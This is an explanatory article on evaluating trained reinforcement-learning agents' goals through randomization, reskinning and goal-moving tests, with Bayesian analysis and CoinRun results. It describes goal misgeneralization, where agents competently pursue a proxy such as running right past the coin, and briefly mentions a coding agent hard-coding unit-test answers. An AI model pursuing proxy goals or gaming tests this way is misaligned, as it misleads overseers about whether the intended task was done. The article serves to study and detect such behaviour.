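For the Rubik's Cube, Akkaya and colleagues had the hand apply a fixed scramble to a solved cube, which is as hard as solving it. This took 43 successful moves: 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. Their best policy, after months of training, completed the full sequence in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6. In those trials, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the system relied on cameras alone, it reached the halfway point twice and never finished.

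### Testing for adaptation within an episode

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), a shorter account for the public, explains the reasoning behind ADR. A network of limited size cannot memorise a solution for every environment, and the researchers suspected that no single fixed way of acting would work in all of them. They expected training to produce a policy that learns about its environment while it acts. They call this *meta-learning*, which Akkaya and colleagues define narrowly as learning about the environment's dynamics.

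They tested the idea in 10,000 simulated trials in which the policy only had to flip the cube. They timed only trials that reached 50 flips, because otherwise flip times could have seemed to improve just because the harder trials had dropped out. The first flip took longest, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster.

In some trials, the researchers disturbed the policy after the 10th and 30th flips. Wiping its memory without changing the cube or the physics slowed the next flip, but the policy then sped up again. Randomly changing the physics while keeping the memory also slowed the policy, and caused more failures than wiping the memory did, probably because the policy was acting on outdated information. Disabling a random joint sharply increased failures, which then gradually declined. The policy never did quite as well after losing a joint midway as it did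 when the joint was broken from the start.

Akkaya and colleagues also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was near chance at the start of an episode but soon passed 80%, although nobody had trained the policy to store the cube's size. For the cube's mass, accuracy was only 50% to 60%, perhaps because mass matters less when turning the faces.

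The evidence for why the policy adapts is much weaker than the evidence that it does. In the block task, accuracy for size rose from 68% with the narrowest ranges to 83% with the widest, which Akkaya and colleagues take as a sign that variety encourages inference. But ADR widens its ranges during training, so the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of variety from that of longer training.

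### What the hand was not trained on

The researchers also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered the hand and cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand could still perform several turns and flips under each condition. OpenAI notes that the hand did not perform at its best, and Akkaya and colleagues did not measure success rates for these tests.

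Training had not simulated a giraffe, but some of the test disturbances were similar in kind to those in training. Training had varied friction, which a glove also changes. It had also mixed the policy's chosen movements with the output of a randomly generated network, and applied random forces and twists to every small piece of the cube, so a poke was a new source of a familiar kind of disturbance. Judging a test by its name alone would overestimate how far it went beyond training.

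The hand also sometimes turned the wrong face. Its best policies could usually turn it back and continue the original move without any new instruction. This behavior is probably goal-directed in a limited sense, because the policy reaches a specified arrangement of the cube by different routes.

But the policy did not choose that arrangement. A conventional solver worked out the moves, and the policy received each target as an input. Its training reward included a term for getting closer to the current target, a bonus for reaching it and a penalty for dropping the cube. The policy therefore had to work out how heavy or slippery its cube was but not what its goal was, whereas a unified success drive would have to work out both.

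Broadened heuristics that use memory could explain much of the adaptation. For example, the policy might change its grip if the last attempt slipped, or push harder if a face has not moved. These heuristics depend on recent events as well as the current input, so the policy can behave differently in two situations that look identical. This is more flexible than ignoring a texture, but it gives no reason to expect the policy to infer what counts as success in a different task.

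### Questions to ask about a randomized training run

- Which settings varied, and did each change the rendering, the dynamics or the layout? One setting can belong to more than one group. A larger cube looks different and also handles differently.

- What were the ranges for the exact version of the policy under test? Tobin and colleagues moved their camera within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm, and Alghonaim and Johns within one of 70 by 40 by 50 cm, yet both could report a "randomized camera". Under ADR, the ranges also change during training, so the starting values are little help.

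- What else disturbed the agent? Random forces, sensor noise and delays may appear under other headings in the training record, and they can make an apparently new test familiar.

- How often did each setting change? If friction stays fixed for an episode, the agent can infer it early and use the answer later. If it changes unpredictably at every step, there is little to learn from the past.

- Could the policy remember, and for how long? An LSTM can carry information through a whole episode. Mozifian and colleagues gave their policy a stack of five images, which provides a much shorter memory. The tester should check whether the memory starts empty in each trial, because leftover information could help or mislead the policy.

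- Has anyone shown that the policy adapts? Good average performance is compatible with a fixed compromise. Wiping the memory or changing the physics partway through a trial gives more direct evidence.

- What stayed the same in every environment? The answer should cover the reward, the position of the goal and the source of any instructions. If the coin was always on the right, or another program always supplied the target, the tester should write that down next to the list of everything that varied.

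## Calculate what a passed test is worth

A judge can tell from the training record which changes of appearance an agent has already practised. The judge can then work out how far a passed reskinning test should change their mind. A pass supports the claim that the agent has a unified success drive only if an agent with such a drive would pass more often than one running on heuristics. If both would pass nearly every time, a pass provides very little evidence for the claim.

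The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. It is the probability of a test result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

### An invented example

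All the numbers in this example are invented. Before testing, a tester gives an agent a 30% chance of having a unified success drive and a 70% chance of running on heuristics, so the odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. (The example leaves out agents with one local goal, such as reaching a particular square, which could also pass.)

Suppose first that the agent trained without augmentation. It would pass 95% of the time if it had a drive, failing only when it could not make out the new scenery, and 30% of the time if it had heuristics, because most of its habits depend on the old scenery. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.30, or 3.17, which raises the odds of a drive to 1.36 and its probability to about 58%.

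If the developer used heavy augmentation, training would have broadened the agent's heuristics. The agent would pass 98% of the time if it had a drive and 93% of the time if it had heuristics. The ratio for a pass would fall to 1.05, and a pass would raise the chance of a drive only to about 31%.

| Training | Result | Probability with a drive | Probability with heuristics | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a drive afterwards |
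|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | Pass | 95% | 30% | 3.17 | 58% |
| No augmentation | Fail | 5% | 70% | 0.07 | 3% |
| Augmentation | Pass | 98% | 93% | 1.05 | 31% |
| Augmentation | Fail | 2% | 7% | 0.29 | 11% |

The tester can also calculate what the test is worth before running it, by weighting how far each possible result would move the estimate by that result's probability. On average, the result will move the estimate by 27 percentage points without augmentation and by about 2 with it.

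After augmentation, a failure still lowers the estimated chance of a drive from 30% to 11%. But the tester should expect a failure only 5.5% of the time, and its effect on the estimate depends on the difference between two small failure rates. An agent with a drive is assumed to fail 2% of the time, and an agent without one 7%. If the first rate were 5%, a failure would lower the estimate only to 23%. If it were 7%, a failure would not change the estimate. The tester should therefore check whether the failed image still showed everything the agent needed.

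We can roughly check the invented pass rates against real ones. In Lee and colleagues' one-level CoinRun experiment, the ordinary agent passed 34.6% of the time and the agent trained on distorted images passed 78.1%. Both could have relied on a memorised route, so these rates may be a fair guide to how often heuristics pass. If we use them in place of the example's 30% and 93%, a pass raises the chance of a drive to 54% without augmentation and to 35% with it. Augmentation reduces the test's value less than in the invented case, but still removes most of it.

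### Why a hundred passes add so little

Many weak tests could add up to strong evidence. If each pass multiplied the odds of a drive by 1.05, a hundred passes would multiply them by about 130 and raise the chance of a drive from 30% to 98%.

This multiplication is valid only if the passes are independent under each hypothesis. Among agents with heuristics, for example, passing one reskin must not make passing the next more likely. But it does if a single cause, such as training on recoloured images, explains all the passes. Once an agent's heuristics no longer depend on colour, further recolourings are no harder than the first.

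To account for this, suppose there is a 90% chance that augmentation broadened the agent's heuristics thoroughly, so that it passes each reskin 98% of the time, as an agent with a drive would. There is a 10% chance that the broadening was incomplete, in which case the agent passes each reskin 48% of the time. The chance of passing a single test is still 93% (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.48).

A hundred passes nearly rule out incomplete broadening, but they cannot distinguish thorough broadening from a drive. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/0.9, or 1.11. The chance of a drive reaches 32% within the first five passes and then stops rising.

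More generally, let *q* be the chance that heuristics, if the agent has them, are broad enough to pass as reliably as a drive. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1/*q*, however many tests the agent passes. A tester who starts out 30% confident that the agent has a drive and wants to reach 95% needs a ratio of about 44, so *q* must be below 2.3%. Few testers could claim a *q* that low for an augmented agent. Even without augmentation, if *q* were 10% because the game itself varies its scenery, no number of passes would raise the tester's confidence above 81%.

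A shared cause also changes how to interpret a few failures in a large batch. An agent that passes 98% of the time will fail an average of two reskins in a hundred, whatever its goal is, so two failures are little evidence about that goal. About fifty failures would be strong evidence of incomplete broadening.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse the same problem in police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. They assume, based on line-up experiments, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They add a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case every witness picks the suspect with 90% probability, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%.

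After the first few witnesses, further agreement makes guilt less likely. Ten witnesses at a fair line-up would all pick a guilty suspect only about 0.14% of the time, so if all ten do, it suggests that the line-up was biased. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

If heuristics pass reskins more reliably than a drive does, a perfect record on them could likewise be evidence against a drive. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes a robotics experiment in which Raffin and colleagues compared trained walking policies with simple oscillators that produce a fixed rhythm and use no sensors. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the researchers added sensor noise, the trained policies got much worse, but the oscillators kept working.

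The conclusion from a long series of tests therefore depends heavily on small differences in pass rates, which a tester can only guess. Suppose thoroughly broadened heuristics pass 99% of the time and a drive still passes 98%. A hundred passes would then lower the probability that the agent has a drive to 15%. If the heuristics pass 97% of the time, the same passes would raise it to 57%. If a tester reports "100 out of 100" without an independent estimate of how often heuristics pass, readers can't tell which case applies.

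Tests that do not share a cause are more useful than extra repaints. According to what philosophers call the *variety-of-evidence thesis*, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Critics had challenged the thesis with a model in which an unreliable source gives random answers. *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) defends it for sources with a systematic bias. Those sources are a closer match here because augmentation pushes every result towards a pass. However, the article also shows that when independence comes in degrees, more of it does not always give stronger confirmation.

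### Two goals that agree on every repaint

The probability argument depends on estimated pass rates, but a separate argument about *identifiability* needs no estimates. It concerns whether a test could distinguish two goals even if the agent made no mistakes.

Under Cherep and colleagues' general definition, a metric fails to identify a property of an agent if two policies can have the same score on it but differ in the property. In one of their examples, two coding agents both get a program to pass its unit tests, one by hard-coding the answers to the failing cases and the other by repairing the underlying fault. The pass rate does not identify which strategy an agent used, so the tester needs another test on which the two agents would get different results.

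For an agent's goal, a repaint cannot be that further test. Call the goal that the reward was meant to teach the *intended goal*, R, and call a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training a *proxy goal*, R̃. Written as a reward function, either goal assigns a number to each step from one state to the next. How well a policy π serves the goal R in a level θ is then

V^R(π; θ) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

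where E is an average over chance events, s_t and a_t are the state and the action at step t, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The level supplies the starting states and the dynamics. The observation map appears nowhere in the formula. As long as the repainted picture still shows the whole state, the same courses of action are best before and after the repaint, for the intended goal and for the proxy alike. If the best way to pursue the proxy was also a best way to pursue the intended goal on the original level, it remains so on every reskin.

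Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the same formula to sort levels into two classes. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal:

argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ)

A level is *distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal scores more than a chosen margin C below the best possible score on the intended goal. When C is zero, every level belongs to exactly one class.

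The definition is one-sided because the worry is an agent that pursues the proxy at the expense of the intended goal. Training on non-distinguishing levels never discourages optimal pursuit of the proxy. An agent trained only on these levels may later stay competent but pursue the proxy where the two goals require different behavior, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove results about which training objectives allow this, and test them, but the definition is enough for judging a reskinning test.

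### A thousand themes on a small grid

A 3-by-3 grid, simplified from a maze in the same paper, illustrates the definition. A mouse starts in the bottom right square and has four moves, each to a neighbouring square. In training, the cheese is always in the top left square, and reaching it earns a reward of 1. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. The example omits discounting because it doesn't affect the point.

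To reach the corner in four moves, the mouse must go up twice and left twice, in any of six orders. All six routes are optimal for the proxy and reach the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing.

A designer now draws the level in a thousand themes, with features such as stone floors, grass floors and neon walls. The grid, the moves and the cheese's position stay the same, so the same six routes are optimal in every theme. A mouse that seeks the corner and a mouse that seeks the cheese both get the cheese every time, so none of the thousand added training levels distinguishes them. Using the themes as a test wouldn't show which mouse was which either, as long as both could see the grid properly.

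Moving the cheese to the top right square while keeping the original theme creates a distinguishing level. A mouse that seeks the cheese gets there in two moves. A mouse that seeks the corner still has six equally good routes, only one of which (up, up, left, left) crosses the top right square. If it picks a route at random, it gets the cheese one time in six. A single trial in which the mouse gets the cheese therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of the cheese-seeker. If the cheese were in the centre, which four of the six routes cross, the ratio would be only 1.5.

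The result also depends on which rival the tester has in mind. A mouse that always goes up until it reaches the wall, and then left, would find the cheese in the top right square every time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these levels "possibly" distinguishing because some ways of pursuing the proxy may do well by accident. Putting the cheese in the bottom left square instead would reveal this mouse's habit.

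Finding the moved cheese does not establish a unified success drive either, because the agent's goal could just be to reach the cheese. Only a test on a different task could rule that out.

The grid also explains why the likelihood ratio in the invented example was 3.17. Agents that see perfectly would give a ratio of 1 on every reskinning test, whether they seek the cheese, seek the corner or follow habits that depend only on the layout. The test is informative only because some agents have habits that depend on the old scenery and fail in the new. Augmentation trains those habits away, so it removes the differences that the test could have detected.

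### Which environments reveal a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward an agent is maximising from its behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask which environments an observer should choose to make this inference. They define an environment by its states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. This definition doesn't include appearance, so an environment that has only been given a new look counts as the same environment.

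For an environment E and an observed policy π, they write K(E, π) for the set of all reward functions under which π would be optimal. After several experiments, the rewards still in the running are those that fit every one of them:

K = K(E₁, π₁) ∩ K(E₂, π₂) ∩ … ∩ K(Eₙ, πₙ)

Each experiment contributes a set of linear inequalities, which the observer can calculate from the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the policy. If the agent behaves the same way after a repaint, the repaint contributes inequalities that the observer already has. Adding them again does not shrink K, no matter how many such repaints the observer tries.

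Amin and Singh illustrate the problem with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on a square y and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows. Its behavior in the original maze fits both explanations, but its behavior in a maze with different walls shows that it values y too. Another maze shows how much, because the agent goes to y instead of x when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

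Well-chosen experiments can remove this kind of ambiguity, called *experimental unidentifiability*. An observer with complete control over the dynamics can first offer the agent choices between pairs of states to find the most and least valuable. The observer then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, adjusting the gamble until the agent is close to indifferent. The number of environments required grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

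A more realistic observer can only move walls. Amin and Singh simulated this on 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They measured the observer's largest error about any square. With a single maze, even the best of many methods had an error of more than 5. After 25 mazes, an observer who chose each maze to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random ways of choosing. The random methods also seemed to stop improving, possibly because typical random mazes provided no further information. So even real changes of layout can stop providing new information about the agent's goal if nobody chooses them to distinguish between rival goals. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also treats observing an agent across several tasks as the way to resolve the ambiguity.

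Langosco and colleagues connect this to trained agents, arguing that goal misgeneralization can arise from experimental unidentifiability, where an agent does not encounter situations that distinguish its goal from the intended one until after training. They also note that Procgen's varied levels were not enough to prevent it.

Amin and Singh's theory assumes that the agent is maximising some reward, which makes the tester's job easier. No experiment can exclude an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, because any behaviour is consistent with indifference. Amin and Singh therefore exempt the indifferent agent from their definition of success. Someone testing for a unified success drive cannot make this exemption, because whether the agent has a goal at all is part of the question. They have to use the likelihood ratio to compare how well goals and habits predict the behaviour.

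### When the proxy is itself cosmetic

The identifiability argument has an exception when a proxy goal depends on the feature that the designer randomizes. Suppose the cheese in the grid is always yellow and nothing else is. "Go to the yellow thing" is then a proxy for "go to the cheese", and changing the colours can separate the two goals.

For example, the cheese could stay in the top left square, with a pebble in the top right. In half of the training levels the cheese is yellow and the pebble blue, and in the other half the colours are swapped. A mouse that goes to the yellow object and stays there now gets the cheese only half the time, while a mouse that seeks the cheese gets it every time, so training favours the cheese-seeker over the yellow-seeker. A mouse that seeks the top left corner also gets the cheese every time, so swapping the colours removes the colour proxy but not the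 position proxy.

This does not contradict the formula for V. To write "go to the yellow thing" as a reward on states, the designer must include each object's colour in the state. Swapping the colours then changes the state, so the swapped version counts as a new level that can be distinguishing. Whether a change is cosmetic therefore depends on which goals the tester is considering.

Colour proxies do occur. One of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents followed an object's colour rather than its shape. A tester who suspects a colour proxy should check two details in the training record.

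The value of a passed test depends partly on whether the randomization varied the object that matters. Mozifian and colleagues varied the background and the colour of the table, but kept the look of the arm and the target constant. An agent that reached for the target's colour would have done just as well in that training. In a task like their red-goal example, though, colour is part of the intended goal rather than a proxy for it.

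The other is whether the objects changed colour independently. A filter that shifts every colour in the image by the same amount will turn the yellow cheese green. A mouse that seeks yellow will then miss the cheese, but one that seeks whatever stands out from the floor will still find it, because the cheese still stands out.

If the training record shows that the right object was independently recoloured, the tester can assign a lower probability, before any test, to the agent using colour as a proxy. Passing a recolouring test then adds little evidence, because training has already penalised the agent for following colour.

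### An uninformative test is not a negative result

A test that cannot show that the agent has a unified drive also doesn't show that the agent lacks one. In the invented example, a pass after augmentation left the chance of a drive at 31%, almost exactly where it started. A critic who concludes from the augmentation that the agent must be a bundle of heuristics is mistaken, because the test provides almost no evidence either way.

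Animal behaviour researchers have long argued over the same step. In their history of the field, Cherep and colleagues describe Morgan's principle that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain its behaviour. They also cite de Waal's warning against treating a lack of evidence for a capacity as evidence that it is absent, since finding it often depends on the methods used.

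Both points can apply to a trained agent. Morgan's principle applies before the test. It is a reason to start with a low probability of a unified drive, so a tester who accepts it might start at 10% instead of 30%, and an augmented pass would then leave the estimate at about 10%. De Waal's warning applies to what the tester concludes from the result, and an augmented pass is little evidence for or against a unified drive.

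So far, the calculation has assumed that augmentation changes how often heuristics pass but not whether the agent develops a drive. But someone who thinks very wide randomization makes general goals more likely might reasonably start at 60%. With the same pass rates, a passed reskin would raise that to 61%. Nearly all of their confidence would come from their view of how training shapes goals, and they would need evidence other than the pass to defend that view.

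## Test with changes of appearance that training left out

When an agent has been trained to ignore new colours, a tester can change something else. A *held-out change* is a kind of change that the developer kept out of training and used only for testing, such as a tilted camera for an agent trained only on recoloured images. Tilting the camera is more informative than another recolouring only if training on colours doesn't make the agent robust to every change of appearance.

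### How far trained invariance carries

Hu and colleagues define invariance relative to a set of transformations chosen by the developer, so it implies nothing about transformations outside the set, except combinations of those in it. If neither shifting an image nor recolouring it changes the agent's response, doing both won't change it either. A new combination of changes from training is therefore a poor held-out test, although real agents are only approximately invariant and may still fail it.

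Image classifiers provide some of the clearest evidence of narrowness. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained separate networks from scratch to sort images into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained each network on one distortion, such as blur, rotation or low contrast, then tested it on all of them. Each network beat human volunteers by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. On other distortions, the training sometimes helped slightly and sometimes lowered accuracy.

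Two of the distortions were kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. Both look like grain to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other. Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks on everything except one kind of noise. These networks did well on all eight kinds of image they were trained on, but got only 11% to 14% right on the missing noise. A network trained on that noise got over 70%, so the noisy images still contained enough information to recognise the objects.

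Other training also helps with changes it did not include. Lee and colleagues trained agents to collect an object in a 3D maze, then changed the look of the walls and floors. Agents with ordinary training scored 55 after training with one set of walls and floors, and 218 after training with 16. Agents trained with one set seen through the random filter scored 358. The filter had varied colours and textures so widely that the new walls and floors affected these agents little, even though they had not seen them in training.

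A tester can't tell how new a change is to an agent by looking at the change. Salt-and-pepper noise was new to a network even though it had been trained on similar-looking grain. Wallpaper left out of training was hardly new to an agent trained on random filters.

### Choosing a held-out change

Choosing a test still starts with the training record. If every transformation in it alters only colour or light, a geometric change such as a rotation is a good candidate.

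A stronger version of a change used in training is a worse test than a new kind of change. A brightness setting just outside the trained range is new to the agent, but a habit that works across that range may well work slightly beyond it. If the agent fails at a much higher setting, the picture may be too washed out to read. Increasing the strength tends to make a test harder for every agent, whatever drives its behaviour.

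The change must also not alter which action is right, and it must keep everything the agent needs in view. Camera changes can easily break the second condition, because a tilt can push a pit off the edge of the screen. Geirhos and colleagues' comparison suggests training a separate agent on the changed images to see whether it can do the task. If that agent learns the task, the images contain enough information. If it also fails, the tester should probably choose another change.

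Finally, the tester needs to check whether the held-out change influenced the agent by some other route. A pretrained image encoder may have learned from tilted photographs. The developer may also have saved many versions of the agent during training and released the one that did best with the tilted camera. The tilt would then have helped select the agent even though it never appeared in a training image. The same precautions apply to text, for example when a tester holds out one kind of runtime error from the training of a language model that uses tools.

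### Did shape or style make the classifiers robust?

An agent may pass a well-chosen held-out test for reasons other than the property its training was supposed to produce. Image classification researchers have faced a similar problem, and the way they separated the effect of the property from the effect of the training is a useful precedent.

Ordinary classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues trained classifiers on *stylised* images, which keep the outlines of a photograph but replace its textures with those of a painting. These classifiers relied more on shape and were more robust to noise and blur. Stylisation is a strong form of data augmentation, so it could have produced this robustness by itself, although many people concluded that the preference for shape was the cause.

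In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested the two explanations by training networks to separate the effect of shape preference from that of stylisation. They used photographs from 20 categories. One new training set consisted of edge maps, which are black-and-white drawings of the outlines in a photograph, with no texture. Others added painted styles to the edge maps or blended the stylised edges with the original photographs. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs, and all classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly.

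The researchers measured shape preference and robustness separately. For shape preference, they showed the networks 100 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, and counted how often each network classified the image by its shape. For robustness, they averaged each network's accuracy over 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths.

| Training images, besides ordinary photographs | Decisions by shape, out of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images |
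|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps quadrupled the number of decisions based on shape, but accuracy on corrupted images fell slightly. Adding painted styles to the edge maps raised that accuracy by almost 10 points. The most robust network had only a weak preference for shape. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the varied styles made the networks robust and that the preference for shape was a byproduct.

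Edge maps lack the fine detail of real photographs, which may have lowered accuracy and hidden some benefit from shape. But a preference for shape clearly wasn't enough to produce the large gain people had credited to it. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) also warns against treating the correlation as causal.

In a reskinning test, the supposed goal corresponds to the shape preference, and augmentation corresponds to the painted styles. Mummadi and colleagues could separate the effects of shape preference and painted styles because the cat-elephant images measured shape preference independently of robustness. A tester who wants to credit a pass to an agent's goal also needs to measure the goal independently of robustness, which more cosmetic tests can't do.

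A network may need only a small internal change to become robust. Mummadi and colleagues took the network trained only on ordinary photographs and retrained just the settings that rescale and shift its internal signals. Its accuracy on blurred images rose from 43% to 77%. The network apparently already had usable features but gave them too little weight. A small late adjustment can therefore turn a held-out change of appearance into a trained one.

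### How current agents cope with unfamiliar scenery

Older benchmarks such as CoinRun often changed several things at once. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform game that lets a tester change one visual feature at a time while keeping the dynamics and reward fixed. The agent earns reward for moving forward, loses some for jumping, dawdling or standing still, and succeeds if it covers a set distance before time runs out.

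They trained and tested standard PPO agents without augmentation on 34 pairs of training and test conditions, with ten runs per pair. The average success rates were as follows.

| Feature changed | Familiar images | Changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and noise filters | 83% | 11% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% |
| Colour of the level layout | 86% | 32% |
| Background | 90% | 42% |
| Distracting objects | 81% | 56% |
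| Look of the agent's character | 76% | 60% |

For these figures, Cherepanov and colleagues recorded the best score each run reached at any point in training, because they wanted to know whether an agent could overcome the change at all. The figures therefore overstate how well a single finished agent is likely to do.

Results vary widely around the averages within each kind of change. Agents trained on a plain black background lost 92% of their success rate on a purple one. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19% on purple, lime and indigo. Agents trained on three background pictures lost nothing on another picture. Holding back one picture from a folder of similar ones therefore tests only a new example of a kind of change the agent saw in training, and an agent without any general goal can be expected to pass.

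Some of the failures are also hard to interpret. Adding seven objects with the same shape and colour as the agent's character cut the success rate by 92%, but a single image may not show which of the eight the agent controls. Under the filters, agents covered only about 12% less ground but almost never finished. A tester could report a near pass or a collapse depending on whether they scored movement or completion, so they should choose the measure in advance.

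Augmenting the training images by pasting coloured boxes over them improved results on seven of the eight hardest pairs, but large gaps remained. Agents trained with several other methods failed to learn the game, probably because cropping and shifting the picture changed the screen positions they needed to time their jumps.

The newest methods do better. *VIGOR* compares nine methods on simulated bodies and robot arms, under seven kinds of visual change covering colours, backgrounds, lighting and camera position. Its own method, which trains for consistent predictions, had the highest average score on both sets of tasks. But on two of the robot-arm tasks, opening a door and inserting a peg, its average score fell from 332 in the easy test scenes to 146 in the extreme ones.

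*VIGOR* describes all of these changes as unseen, but some resemble changes its method made to the training images. The method blends half of those images with photographs of places, so a video playing behind the robot is not entirely unfamiliar. It also shifts the images by a few pixels, which resembles a small movement of the camera. The method handles the small camera movements in the main tests well, but larger geometric changes, such as rotating the camera, remain difficult. On the hardest background videos, SimGRL, which adds irrelevant backgrounds during training, scored best.

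One result suggests that trained invariance is not always narrow. The *VIGOR* agents still did well on three tasks when random filters, or a technique that masks some of an image's spatial frequencies, replaced the blended photographs. Consistency training may have made the agents steady under a wider range of changes than any single augmentation would suggest. If methods like this become common, testers will find it harder to choose a change that is new to the agent.

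### What a held-out pass adds

If the agent passes a test with a kind of change in appearance that training left out entirely, its perception is more general than training required. This counts against the explanation that the agent only learned to tolerate the particular appearances it was trained on. But the agent could use general perception whether it is pursuing a goal or just has a habit of jumping wherever the ground ends.

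Cherepanov and colleagues prove that, for an agent without memory, changing the observation map can affect results only by changing how the agent acts in each state. If the agent acts exactly as before under a change of appearance that training left out, the same goals and habits remain possible as after any other change.

Making the cosmetic test harder also doesn't necessarily make it better at distinguishing a unified success drive from heuristics. In the invented example with heavy augmentation, an agent with a drive passed 98% of the time and one with heuristics 93%. If the held-out change leaves only 40% of agents of either type able to make out the scene, the pass rates drop to about 39% and 37%, but the likelihood ratio is still 1.05. A failure now lowers the chance of a drive only from 30% to 29%, because most agents that fail do so because they can't make out the scene.

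The ratio improves if fewer of the heuristic agents can make out the scene. If only 30% could, a pass would raise the chance that the agent has a drive from 30% to about 38%. A tester could defend this assumption by arguing that pursuing one goal in many settings requires more general perception, but none of these experiments tested that claim.

A policy can be unaffected by changes of appearance because it ignores what is on the screen. Cherepanov and colleagues also ran a policy in their game that only moves right and jumps. It succeeds 59% of the time, about as often as the trained agents did after a change to their character, and more often than they did after any of the other five kinds of change. A tester who looked only at success rates could mistake it for the most robust agent, but its total reward was far worse than the trained agents', presumably because the game deducts reward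 for every jump.

Passing a test with appearances left out of training is most useful as preparation for a different test, such as moving the coin. Suppose an agent has shown that it can find the coin and the pits in unfamiliar scenery. If it then runs past the moved coin, the tester has less reason to blame its perception.

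## Test by moving the goal

Moving the coin to the middle of a CoinRun level can separate an agent that seeks the coin from one that just runs right, which repainting the level cannot do. The coin-seeker should go to the coin, but the runner has no reason to.

Langosco and colleagues built four tests of this kind. In each, they trained an agent with a reward that correctly described the task, then changed the game so that the intended goal and a likely proxy required different actions. The agents were neural networks without memory, trained with PPO, usually on 100,000 levels. In the changed games, the agents kept their skills but used them to pursue something other than the reward. Repeating the training produced the same result.

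### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the coin was always next to the end wall during training. For testing, Langosco and colleagues put it in a random reachable place. The agent still got past the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

They counted two kinds of failure separately. A failure of capability meant that the agent died or got stuck, and they measured this on levels where the coin was usually at the end. Goal misgeneralization meant that the agent missed a randomly placed coin but still reached the end. Without this separation, a low score on moved coins could just mean that the agent kept falling into pits.

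They then trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was in a random place during training. Moving the coin to a random place in just 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made agents run past it much less often. Doing so in more levels reduced this further.

Just 2% of levels can matter because the other 98% do not favour either goal. In that 2%, an agent that runs past the coin can lose its entire reward, so training can favour one that seeks the coin. How rare these levels can be and still affect training depends on the training method.

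To compare this result with reskinning, we need to know whether the scenery varied too. If every training level had looked the same, the experiment would show that varying the coin's position helps, but not whether varying the scenery would also have helped. Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, which Cobbe and colleagues built with varied scenery. Procgen has options that remove the backgrounds or limit a game to one visual theme, but they are off by default, and Langosco and colleagues do not list them among their settings.

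The scenery therefore almost certainly varied in training, along with the layout. The agent still learned to run right, although a small amount of variety in the coin's position largely prevented this. The experiment did not include an agent trained on fixed scenery, so it cannot show whether the varied scenery had some smaller effect on the agent's goal.

### How often would a blind agent get the coin?

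An agent that collects a moved coin may have run into it by accident. CoinRun levels are long and fairly narrow, so an agent running right will often touch a coin it isn't pursuing. Before interpreting a success rate, a tester needs to know how often an agent that can't see the coin would collect it.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent with the coin at the right-hand end of the level, following Langosco and colleagues, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin 59.13% of the time. A policy that ignored the screen and switched randomly between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right collected it 55.50% of the time, so the trained agent's score is less of a success than it looks on its own.

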